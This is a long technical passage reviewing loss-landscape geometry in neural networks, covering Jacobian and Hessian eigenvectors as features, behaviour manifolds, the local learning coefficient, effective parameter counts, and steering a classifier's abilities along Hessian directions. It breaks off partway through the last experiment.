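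Two functions are orthogonal here if their products sum to zero over the data. Each direction $v$ has a function $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot v$, whose values on the data are $Jv$. For the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, these values are the left singular vectors of $J$ multiplied by the singular values, so the functions are orthogonal. Each eigenvalue is the squared size of its function, and a zero eigenvalue means that the network has fewer independent functions than parameters. If these functions are the network's features, a basin is broad when the features are few or small.

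The algebra is right for squared error at a perfect fit, but it is not clear that the functions should be called features. A feature here is simply defined as an entry of $J$. This seems natural in the example because $f$ is linear in its parameters, so its derivatives are the functions written in the formula. In a deep network, the derivative with respect to one weight has no such interpretation. The derivation also holds for any smooth function, so it cannot by itself show that the eigenvectors match the features that interpretability researchers look for in neural networks.

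A test of the claim needs features defined without reference to $J$, and Lin used some.

### Fourier features in modular addition

Lin trained a network with 512 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 29. The network receives $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 28, and has one output for each possible answer. Its hidden units square their inputs. The training set contained 70% of the 841 possible pairs, and the loss was squared error. The network reached full accuracy on the training pairs long before it could answer the others correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

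Earlier work had derived weights that solve this task, and the trained network approximates them. Before squaring, each hidden unit computes waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$, with shifts. Squaring multiplies the waves together, and since

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

the products contain waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. The output layer combines these so that the waves in $a-b$ cancel and those in $a+b$ reinforce one another at the right answer. With 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, there are 28 waves for $a$, 28 for $b$, 28 for the sum and 28 for the difference.

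The eigenvalues of the per-class eNTK, averaged over classes, fell into two blocks of 56 with a sharp drop after each. To compare a block with a family of waves, Lin took an orthonormal basis of each and summed the squared inner products between the two bases. This sum reaches its maximum of 28 when the family lies entirely inside the block.

| | Waves in $a$ | Waves in $a+b$ | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
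| Larger eigenvalues (1–56) | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Smaller eigenvalues (57–112) | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The waves in $b$ also lay in the block of larger eigenvalues, and the waves in $a-b$ lay in the other block. The score expected by chance is $28\times56/841$, or about 1.86, which agrees with the result for the random vectors. Networks trained on addition modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

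These overlaps are very high, but for the block of larger eigenvalues they are little evidence of learning, because that block matched the waves in $a$ and $b$ even before training. The first layer's kernel contains the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero unless they share a value of $a$ or of $b$. At random initial weights, the remaining factors are nearly the same for every value, so shifting all the values of $a$ or $b$ leaves the kernel almost unchanged. Any kernel with that symmetry has waves as eigenvectors.

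The other block is better evidence because its overlap with the waves in $a+b$ was small at the start, rose smoothly, and grew fastest around the time the network began to generalise. However, the task has a shift symmetry, and a trained kernel that respected it would also have waves as eigenvectors. The scores also compare whole spaces rather than single vectors, so they would be just as high if every eigenvector in a block were a mixture of all 56 waves.

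### Chosen frequencies in a transformer

Lin's next experiment avoids part of the symmetry problem. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the main run it used frequencies 1 and 12 of the 14 available. We cannot predict that choice from the task's symmetry, so a match with those frequencies must reflect what this network learned.

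Lin compared the eigenvectors of each layer's kernel with the waves at the two chosen frequencies. There are four "input" waves, which add the wave in $a$ to the wave in $b$, and four "sum" waves in $a+b$. A score of 4 is a perfect match.

| Weights | Eigenvectors | Input waves | Sum waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output and value | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| Feed-forward input | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
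| Feed-forward output | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Feed-forward output | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. Lin suggests that the fifth leading eigenvector holds a constant pattern. Four other seeds gave similar results with lower scores. The weakest match was in a network with four chosen frequencies, which scored from 3.43 to 5.45 out of 8 and answered only 67% of the unseen pairs correctly.

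For the last layers, these results partly restate what the activations contain. The unembedding matrix is a last layer, so its per-class kernel depends only on the hidden vectors that enter it, and the kernel's eigenvectors are the principal components of these vectors, computed without subtracting the mean. The kernel of the feed-forward output matrix is the table of inner products between the feed-forward units' activations, times a constant for each class. For earlier weights, the kernel also includes how the rest of the network responds to a change, so gradients could reveal something there that activations do not.

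### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

No one knows the true algorithm of a language model, so Lin used grammatical labels for Gemma-3-270M. The dataset had 128 short passages from children's stories for each of eight parts of speech. In each passage, the actual next word and the model's predicted word both belonged to that part of speech. A language-processing toolkit also labelled six other properties of the predicted word, such as past tense or plural.

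The 25 singular vectors from each of the model's 18 layers gave 450 candidates. For each label, Lin used half of the passages to pick the best candidate and its sign, and the other half to test it. The test score is the probability that a random passage with the label scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. As a baseline, Lin applied the same procedure to the top 25 principal components of the activations in each layer.

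| Label of the next word | eNTK direction | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel directions did better on 13 of the 14 labels, all except third person. With three new samples of passages, they did better in 36 of 41 comparisons. Some directions were easy to interpret from their highest-scoring passages alone. For one direction in layer 16, the 20 highest-scoring passages all stopped just before the plain form of a verb, after words such as "wanted to" or "didn't".

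However, the comparison favours the kernel, because the labels describe the model's next word and the kernel consists of gradients of the next-word logits. PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they affect the output. A harder test for the kernel would be a label for something the model tracks without immediately predicting it, such as who is speaking in the story.

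Lin's measurements answer part of the objection that the argument only renames the entries of $J$. The singular vectors of $J$ matched the waves and the grammatical labels far better than chance, and both are defined independently of $J$. The transformer's frequencies show that the match can depend on training. But Lin decomposed the kernels of single outputs or single layers, and the resulting directions need not be eigenvectors of the full Hessian. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, because no experiment changed the model along these directions.

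In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) give further evidence that training shapes the kernel. They trained a regression network to predict, from chemical composition alone, the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. They then made the predictions with the kernel in place of the network. The average error was 2.24 kelvin with the trained kernel, 21.7 with the kernel at the random initial weights, and 2.11 with the network itself.

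A two-dimensional map of the kernel's distances retained 92% of the variance. Known families, such as the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, appeared as clusters on the map, not as single eigenvectors. CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂, which physicists group together for their unusual electrons, were close in the kernel's distances even though they have no elements in common. Kaplan and colleagues named the clusters by hand and found some hard to label.

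### Why orthogonality can mix features

Suppose a network has two features, and each example uses only one of them. Examples with the first feature have the behavioural gradient $(1, 0)$, and examples with the second have $(0.6, 0.8)$. If both are equally common, then with one example of each,

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

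The eigenvectors are $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, with eigenvalue 1.6, and $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$, with eigenvalue 0.4. A step along the first raises the output equally on both kinds of example, and a step along the second raises it on one kind and lowers it on the other. Neither eigenvector corresponds to a single feature, although the two gradients separate the features perfectly.

Perpendicular features can also mix if their eigenvalues are equal, as they would be here if the second gradient were $(0,1)$. The SVD gives at most $P$ directions, but a network might store more than $P$ circuits by letting them overlap.

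### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, replace the requirement that directions be perpendicular with the requirement that each example use only a few of them. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

1. Pair each example with another one at random and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are.
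2. Take the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights, treating the other example's output as fixed. By the chain rule, it is a weighted sum of the first example's behavioural gradients.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix to get one coefficient per direction, and keep only the largest 10% of the coefficients in the batch.
4. Rebuild the gradient from the remaining coefficients and a learned set of directions, and adjust both to reduce the error.

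Each direction, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork, must also have low rank when written as weight matrices. This reduces computation and fits their expectation that a circuit used by few examples handles few features. In the two-feature example, the search could return $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, because each alone reconstructs the gradients of its own examples.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks with known circuits. The simplest network compresses five inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. L3D found five subnetworks, one per input, with a reconstruction error of 19%. They link the error to interference between inputs that are active together.

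The next network had ten inputs and five hidden units. Each output was a different weighted sum of the inputs, so the circuits shared weights. L3D found one subnetwork per input with an error of 6.4%, and the coefficients recovered from the subnetworks had a squared correlation of 0.92 with the original ones. This test is the most relevant to the problem of mixing because the circuits' directions are not perpendicular.

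A third network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active together. L3D had eight subnetworks available but used only six, one for each group. Rank-1 subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-5 ones, so the method did not reveal the true rank of the circuits.

The last network had four hidden layers and squared each of its five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. Part of the error probably comes from keeping only 10% of the subnetworks, a setting Chrisman and colleagues used throughout. With five subnetworks, that leaves an average of half a subnetwork per example. When limited to three subnetworks, L3D found subnetworks for only three of the five inputs. An SVD requires neither setting, and computing more directions does not change the ones already found.

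Results on real models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues divided one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. Many of the subnetworks had a clear role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". In a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were idle and many of the rest were harder to interpret. All of these tests compare L3D with known circuits or human judgement rather than with an SVD of the same gradients, so they do not measure how much mixing the method avoids.

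## What do zero and near-zero values say about flat directions?

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian or a zero singular value of $J$ describes only very small steps and does not determine what happens over longer ones.

In the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ at its perfect fit $a=b=1$, both values are zero along $(1,-1)$, but the loss still rises to $2.5t^4$ when $a$ increases by $t$ and $b$ decreases by $t$. If $b$ instead stays equal to $1/a$ as $a$ grows, the weights follow the curve $ab=1$ and the loss stays exactly zero at any distance. The zero eigenvector is tangent to that curve at $(1,1)$. A direction with a zero value may therefore be tangent to a curved set of equivalent networks, but in other cases no such set exists.

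### Behaviour manifolds

A behaviour manifold is the set of parameter values that give identical outputs on a fixed dataset. Hebbar constructs it one input at a time for a network with $P$ parameters and a single output. Fixing the output on one input confines the parameters to a surface of dimension $P-1$. Fixing it on a second input usually removes another dimension, so $N$ inputs usually leave a set of dimension $P-N$. If two of the surfaces are parallel, the second doesn't remove a dimension, and the remaining set has dimension greater than $P-N$.

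The behavioural gradients limit how large it can be. When the weights move along the manifold, no output changes, so the direction of movement has a zero inner product with every behavioural gradient. The gradients are therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and

$$\dim(\text{manifold}) \le P - \mathrm{rank}(J)$$

The two-weight network reaches this limit. It has two weights and $J$ has rank 1, and the curve $ab=1$ is one-dimensional.

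The inequality holds in one direction only. In a comment on Hebbar's post, Becker-Kahn identified the submersion theorem as the standard result behind the argument. If the rank of $J$ equals the number of outputs, the set near that point is a smooth manifold whose dimension is exactly $P$ minus that number. This requires at least as many parameters as outputs, which ordinary image classifiers have on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. A related theorem requires only that the rank of $J$ stay constant near the point, and gives a dimension of exactly $P-\mathrm{rank}(J)$.

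Where the rank of $J$ drops at the point itself, the manifold's dimension can be much smaller than the limit. Hebbar gives an example with three parameters and two inputs. The output on one input depends only on the distance of the weights from $(-1,0,0)$, and the output on the other only on their distance from $(1,0,0)$. On the line through these two points the gradients are parallel, so $J$ has rank 1 and the limit is 2. But the two spheres of constant output touch at a single point, so no other weights give the same outputs, and the manifold's dimension is 0.

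The set may also fail to be a manifold. At $a=b=0$ the two-weight network has $J=0$, so the limit is 2. The weights that give the same outputs are those with $ab=0$, which form two lines that cross at that point. Hebbar treats such points as edge cases because they make up a vanishing share of parameter space. That argument is weaker for trained weights, since training does not pick points at random.

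### How common are rank-deficient solutions?

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that, for smooth networks with one output and more parameters ($P$) than examples ($N$), the set of weights with zero loss is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension $P-N$, after an arbitrarily small change to the dataset if one is needed. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states the version for $C$ outputs, where the dimension is $P-NC$. The proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that for almost every choice of targets, $J$ has full rank at every perfect fit.

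Targets can be special in this way when a smaller network could have produced them. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the zero-loss set of a one-hidden-layer network with $h$ more units than it needs. With unlimited data covering the whole input space, the set is a connected union of flat subspaces, each of dimension at least $h$.

With one spare unit, for example, the unit's outgoing weight can be zero while its incoming weights take any values. The spare unit can also duplicate another unit, with that unit's outgoing weight split between the two in any way. Each option gives a flat subspace, and the two subspaces meet where the duplicate's outgoing weight is zero. Near that point, the flat set has branches of different dimensions, so no single tangent space describes it.

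### Discarded information

Hebbar proposed that $J$ would have low rank because networks discard information. Suppose $m$ inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Their behavioural gradients are then identical for all weights after that layer and can differ only in the $p$ weights before it. The $m$ gradients span at most $p+1$ dimensions, so they must be linearly dependent if $m > p+1$. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that outputs zero also blocks the gradient to the weights before it.

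Suppose a network with three weights computes $f(x) = b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)+c$, with $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, and take the inputs 1, −1 and −2 with targets 1, 0 and 0. The hidden unit outputs zero on both negative inputs, so the rows of $J$ are $(1,1,1)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and its rank is 2. If the three gradients were independent, this solution would be isolated. Instead, the solutions near it form the curve $ab=1$, $c=0$.

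The example also shows how fragile exact dependence is. If the target for −2 changes from 0 to 0.01, no weights fit all three examples, which is consistent with the theorem about generic targets. Real classification datasets repeat the same label many times, so exact dependence is still possible, but it relies on that repetition.

Becker-Kahn objected that low rank need not mean the network has discarded information. In the two-weight network, for example, the gradients on the inputs 1 and 2 are parallel, but the hidden unit takes different values on the two inputs, so no information has been lost. The rank is low because the network has only one way to change its function. Becker-Kahn also warned that, if information loss is defined loosely, the claim could simply restate what low rank means.

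For squared error, the rank of $J$ is linked to the rank of the Hessian. Hebbar suggested extending this link to softmax classifiers by treating the probabilities, instead of the logits, as the behaviour. The gradients of the probabilities form the matrix $SJ$, which has the same rank as $G$. The Hessian's rank can still differ because the Hessian also contains the residual term.

Zeros in $J$ and the Hessian describe the network's behaviour only on the dataset's own inputs. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that some pixels in a set of digit images were blank in every validation image. The weights that read those pixels can take any value without affecting the outputs on that set, so they give exact zeros in both $J$ and the Hessian. Changing them could still change the label of an image with ink in one of those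 places. Weight decay reduces this risk because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, it pushes weights that read unused directions towards zero, so unfamiliar activity in those directions has little effect on the trained network.

Hebbar's own experiments gave the theory little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the manifold did not seem to predict which solution training would find. Adding parameters also made solutions with a rank-deficient Hessian less likely. Hebbar later wrote that the post had not held up well and that its precise claim no longer seemed relevant to practical networks. An approximate version, with small determinants instead of low rank, seemed salvageable, but its value was doubtful.

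### Flatness that second derivatives cannot see

Even with a single weight, losses with different shapes can have a zero second derivative at their minimum. The losses $w^2$, $w^4$ and $w^6$ all have their minimum at zero, where the second derivative is 2 for $w^2$ but zero for both $w^4$ and $w^6$. The table gives the width of the interval around zero in which each loss stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

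| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Width for ε = 10⁻¹² | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 1/4 |
| $w^6$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/6 |

The interval's width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$ for the loss $w^{2k}$, so making the tolerance $\varepsilon$ a million times smaller shrinks the interval by a factor of 1,000 for $w^2$, 32 for $w^4$ and 10 for $w^6$. A comment on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* uses these losses to argue that any analysis based on second derivatives misses large differences between degenerate minima.

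### The local learning coefficient

The exponent in that power is the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter values give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a local minimum in which the loss exceeds its minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

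$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\Lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m=1$, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^\Lambda$. Specifying the weights then takes about $\Lambda$ more bits each time a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ is halved, so a network with a lower coefficient is more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler.

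If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, $\Lambda = P/2$. If some are zero, the loss along each eigenvector does not determine $\Lambda$. For example, the losses $x^2+y^4$ and $(x-y^2)^2$ have the same Hessian at the origin and are equal along both coordinate axes. But the first is zero only at the origin and has $\Lambda = 3/4$, while the second is zero along the curve $x=y^2$ and has $\Lambda = 1/2$.

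The two-weight network at $(1,1)$ behaves like the second loss. Its low-loss region is a strip around $ab=1$ whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\Lambda=1/2$. Along the eigenvectors, the loss rises quadratically in one direction and quartically in the other, which would wrongly suggest $\Lambda=3/4$. If the targets are all zero, the loss is $2.5(ab)^2$ and every second derivative vanishes at $a=b=0$. There, $\Lambda$ is still $1/2$ because the low-loss region follows the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$. Their crossing raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2.

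The rank of the Hessian therefore gives only limits on the coefficient:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{rank}(H) \;\le\; \Lambda \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{rank}(H) + \tfrac14\big(P-\mathrm{rank}(H)\big)$$

Bushnaq and colleagues use the lower limit, which is exact when the weights can move freely along the zero directions without changing the loss. The upper limit holds because the leading term of a smooth loss at a minimum cannot be cubic, or the loss would decrease on one side of the minimum. After the quadratic part is separated out, the remaining loss therefore rises at most like a fourth power. Each positive eigenvalue contributes 1/2 to $\Lambda$, and each zero eigenvalue contributes between 0 and 1/4.

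### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume of a region in millions of dimensions by filling it with sample points. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly near the trained values $\theta^*$ and record how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

$$\hat\Lambda = N\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\bar L(\theta)\big]-\bar L(\theta^*)\Big),\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log N}$$

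where $\bar L$ is the mean loss over $N$ examples. The expectation is over weights drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\!\big(-N\beta\bar L(\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big)$. The $\gamma$ term keeps the samples close to the trained weights.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient of a small batch, pulls them back slightly towards $\theta^*$, and adds Gaussian noise. The average loss along the path, excluding an initial period, estimates the expectation. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

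We can check the formula by hand on the one-weight losses. Without the pull towards $\theta^*$, the average of $w^{2k}$ under a density proportional to $\exp(-N\beta w^{2k})$ is $1/(2kN\beta)$. Multiplying by $N\beta$ gives $1/(2k)$, which is $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/6$ for the three losses.

For deep linear networks, theory gives the true coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at minima reached by stochastic gradient descent. No one knows the true values for ordinary classifiers such as ResNet18. For these, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than treating a single estimate as an exact count.

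The estimate also describes the landscape at a particular height above the minimum. With 50,000 examples, $N\beta$ is about 4,600, so a coefficient of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise of about 0.22 in the mean loss. This is far from the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$ in the definition. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the samples can have lower loss than the trained network, which can make the estimate negative.

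### The effective parameter count

To count how many parameters a network really uses, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the definition in two ways. They replaced the training loss with their behavioural loss, and they kept $\varepsilon$ finite, because a real network contains small imperfections that an analysis should ignore. The coefficient at scale $\varepsilon$ is the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$, and the effective parameter count is twice that slope:

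$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\,\frac{d\log V(\varepsilon)}{d\log\varepsilon}$$

A single weight with loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ and $c=0.1$ has a second derivative of 0.02 at zero, so the Hessian has full rank and the weight counts as one parameter as $\varepsilon \to 0$. The effective count is 0.99 at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, 0.72 at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, and 0.52 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the quartic term dominates. The change happens near $\varepsilon=c^4$, not near $c^{1/4}$ as the paper prints. A small positive eigenvalue can therefore behave like a zero at the $\varepsilon$ that matters. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of $\varepsilon$ an open problem and suggest basing it on the question at hand, for example on how much networks trained from different random seeds differ.

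One way to estimate the count is to look for structures that let the weights change with little or no effect on the output. If the activations entering a layer satisfy a linear relation on every example, the layer's weights can change along that relation without changing its output. This removes one effective parameter for each unit in the layer. Near-dependence has a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a direction whose typical activation is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ removes the same number of effective parameters at scale $\varepsilon$.

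Redundancy in the gradients flowing back to a layer also gives zero eigenvalues, but the loss may not be flat in those directions. Suppose the final output is insensitive, to first order, to some direction in a layer's output. A weight change that pushes the layer's output in that direction has no first-order effect, but a larger push can change how later units respond, and the loss may then rise through higher-order terms. Zero eigenvalues from dependent activations don't have this problem, because the weight change alters nothing downstream.

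A second way is to measure the volume itself. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, choose random directions, and find how far the network can move along each before its predictions differ from the original ones by a set KL divergence. The volume is proportional to the average of the $P$-th powers of these distances. With millions of parameters, a few very wide directions dominate that average, and random sampling almost never finds them, so a plain estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

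They therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the bias. To decide which directions are flat, they use the Hessian's eigenvectors for very small networks and the gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores for large ones. For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters and a cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimate that random initial weights would land in the region with probability $1/10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 12 decimal digits per parameter. That figure reflects how precisely the weights must be set and how unusual the trained weights are under the initial distribution. Repeating the measurement at several cutoffs would give the slope that defines $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ if the errors in the volumes were small or nearly constant across cutoffs.

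### Counting values that are not quite zero

The spectra of real networks rarely have a gap between small and zero eigenvalues, so any count of flat directions depends on a threshold. The "numerical rank" is the number of eigenvalues above a stated threshold. If the power laws that Meterez and colleagues fitted to their language model held throughout, lowering the threshold tenfold would multiply the numerical rank by 11 for $G$ and by about 35 for the Hessian.

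Exact counts exist for deep linear networks under squared error. Let $q$ be the smallest layer width, counting inputs and outputs, and let $d$ be the number of inputs. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* proves that if the weight matrices have the highest rank their shapes allow, as random initial weights do, then

$$\mathrm{rank}(G) = q\,(d+C-q)$$

It also proves an upper bound on the rank of the whole Hessian, which exceeds the measured rank by only $q^2$. The measured number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of weights in a network with $q$ fewer units in every layer.

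For a linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, these formulas give the values in the first row below. The second row gives the values for hidden layers twice as wide.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Rank of Hessian before fitting | Rank of $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 | 2,720 | 1,440 | 640 |
| 60 and 40 | 6,640 | 2,440 | 640 |

The rank of $G$ stays at 640 because the network computes a single $64\times10$ matrix, so its function can change in only 640 independent ways. Once training removes the errors, the residual term vanishes and the rank of the Hessian also falls to 640. The extra 3,920 weights of the wider network then add only zero eigenvalues.

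In linear networks, the ranks of full Hessians, computed in double precision on images shrunk to 64 pixels, matched the formulas' predictions exactly. With ReLU or tanh units, many of the predicted zeros became tiny nonzero eigenvalues, so counting at machine precision gave a much higher rank. The linear formula still predicted where the group of near-zero eigenvalues begins. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, trained with cross-entropy, keeping only as many leading eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts reproduced the Hessian closely.

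That agreement is empirical, and the proven result for nonlinear networks is much weaker. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the data, the paper proves only that $G$ has at least one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit when the inputs span the full input space. ReLU's rescaling symmetry accounts for one zero per unit, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same positive number leaves the function unchanged. With 64 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs, the theorem guarantees 30 zeros among 2,220 eigenvalues, while the linear formula puts 1,580 at or near zero. The other 1,550 directions are flat only relative to a threshold. The formulas cover only fully connected networks, so they don't predict how many eigenvalues are at or near zero in convolutional classifiers or transformers.

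## What happens when the weights are moved along these directions?

A short step along an eigenvector changes the loss by about as much as its eigenvalue predicts. The prediction stays accurate for the longest steps along directions of large positive curvature and fails at much shorter steps along directions of negative curvature. Longer steps can damage one ability of a network while leaving another almost intact. Gradient descent also moves the weights along these directions, and its stability depends on the largest eigenvalue.

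### The basic test

Take a unit eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, move the trained weights a distance $t$ along it in each direction, and compute the loss on the data that gave the Hessian. Averaging the two losses cancels the gradient term and any cubic term, so the prediction is

$$\tfrac12\big[L(\theta^*+tv)+L(\theta^*-tv)\big]-L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac12\lambda t^2$$

with an error proportional to $t^4$. For the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ at its perfect fit $a=b=1$, the top eigenvector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and its eigenvalue is 10:

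| Step $t$ | Loss at $+t$ | Loss at $-t$ | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9.16 | 2.09 | 5.63 | 5.00 |

At a step of 0.5, the loss on one side is twice the loss on the other, but the average of the two is within about 3% of the prediction. Measuring the loss on only one side can therefore make a correct eigenvalue look wrong.

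The control is a random step of the same length. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the average change in loss under small Gaussian noise as half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. For a random step of length $t$ in a network with $P$ weights, the average change is therefore $\tfrac12 t^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/P$. Suppose a network has a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 100, one of −50, and the rest zero. The average curvature along a random direction is then 0.00095, about 100,000 times smaller than along the top eigenvector. A random step would have to be more than 300 times as long to change the loss by the same amount, if the quadratic approximation still held at that distance.

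In this example, the loss would curve downwards along only about one random direction in a thousand, so random steps almost always make the point look like a minimum. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) shows the same effect in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121. The loss rose on every side when plotted along random directions, on both training and test data, but plots along the dominant Hessian directions showed that the same points were saddles.

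### How far the prediction holds

In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) tested the quadratic prediction of the loss on a convolutional network with 3.3 million weights, trained on MNIST. They measured each step as a multiple $\alpha$ of the gradient's component along the eigenvector, as an optimiser would. Along the direction of largest positive curvature, the prediction stayed acceptable up to $\alpha=1$, although it overestimated the change in loss for large steps. Along the direction of most negative curvature, it failed once $|\alpha|$ passed 0.05. The prediction must fail at some distance in this direction, because a downward parabola falls without limit and the cross-entropy loss cannot go below zero.

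Moving the weights by $-\alpha c$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and gradient component $c$ changes the quadratic loss by $-\alpha c^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2\lambda c^2$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the loss is lowest at $\alpha=1/\lambda$. Alain and colleagues searched for the best step size along each eigenvector they had computed. It was roughly $1/\lambda$ when the curvature was positive, but unrelated to the eigenvalue when the curvature was negative. The largest possible reductions in loss came from individual directions of negative curvature, but there were far fewer of these, so the directions of positive curvature gave a larger total reduction. These comparisons covered only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, less than 0.01% of the spectrum.

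Steep directions also kept their curvature better than negatively curved ones as training moved the weights. Alain and colleagues took the top eigenvector from one training step and measured the curvature along it at other steps. This curvature followed the trend of the top eigenvalue. An eigenvector with negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps.

How far the quadratic approximation holds depends on the network and its scale. For a small network trained on MNIST, *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* reports that it held only for displacements up to about 0.1. Removing the weights' whole component along an eigenvector can move them much farther. In the same paper, when the network was rebuilt by adding back its components along the eigenvectors, starting with the largest eigenvalues, it reached full accuracy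 only after the components with negative eigenvalues were restored. Ranking directions by curvature therefore does not rank them by their importance to the network's function.

### Damaging one ability and keeping another

In 2023 two AI alignment researchers tested whether Hessian eigenvectors could separate two abilities of one classifier. They generated random black-and-white patterns on a 6 by 6 grid, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged them to the 28 by 28 pixels of an MNIST digit. They then averaged each pattern, pixel by pixel, with a digit that had the same label, so either the pattern or the digit was enough to identify the label.

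A small convolutional network trained only on the mixed images reached about 95% accuracy on them. It also scored above 50% on pure digits and on pure patterns, where guessing would give 10%. So it had learned both ways of finding the label, although either would have been enough. For the steering tests, the researchers used a version with extra pretraining, which gave it high accuracy on all three kinds of image. From some quick observations, they judged that the network without the extra pretraining behaved similarly.

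To damage one ability, they changed the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I-V^\top V)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a top eigenvector of the Hessian for the ability being damaged, computed only on that ability's pure images. The rows of $V$ are the top Hessian eigenvectors for the ability being preserved. The matrix $I-V^\top V$ removes the component of $v$ along those rows, and $t$ sets the size of the change.

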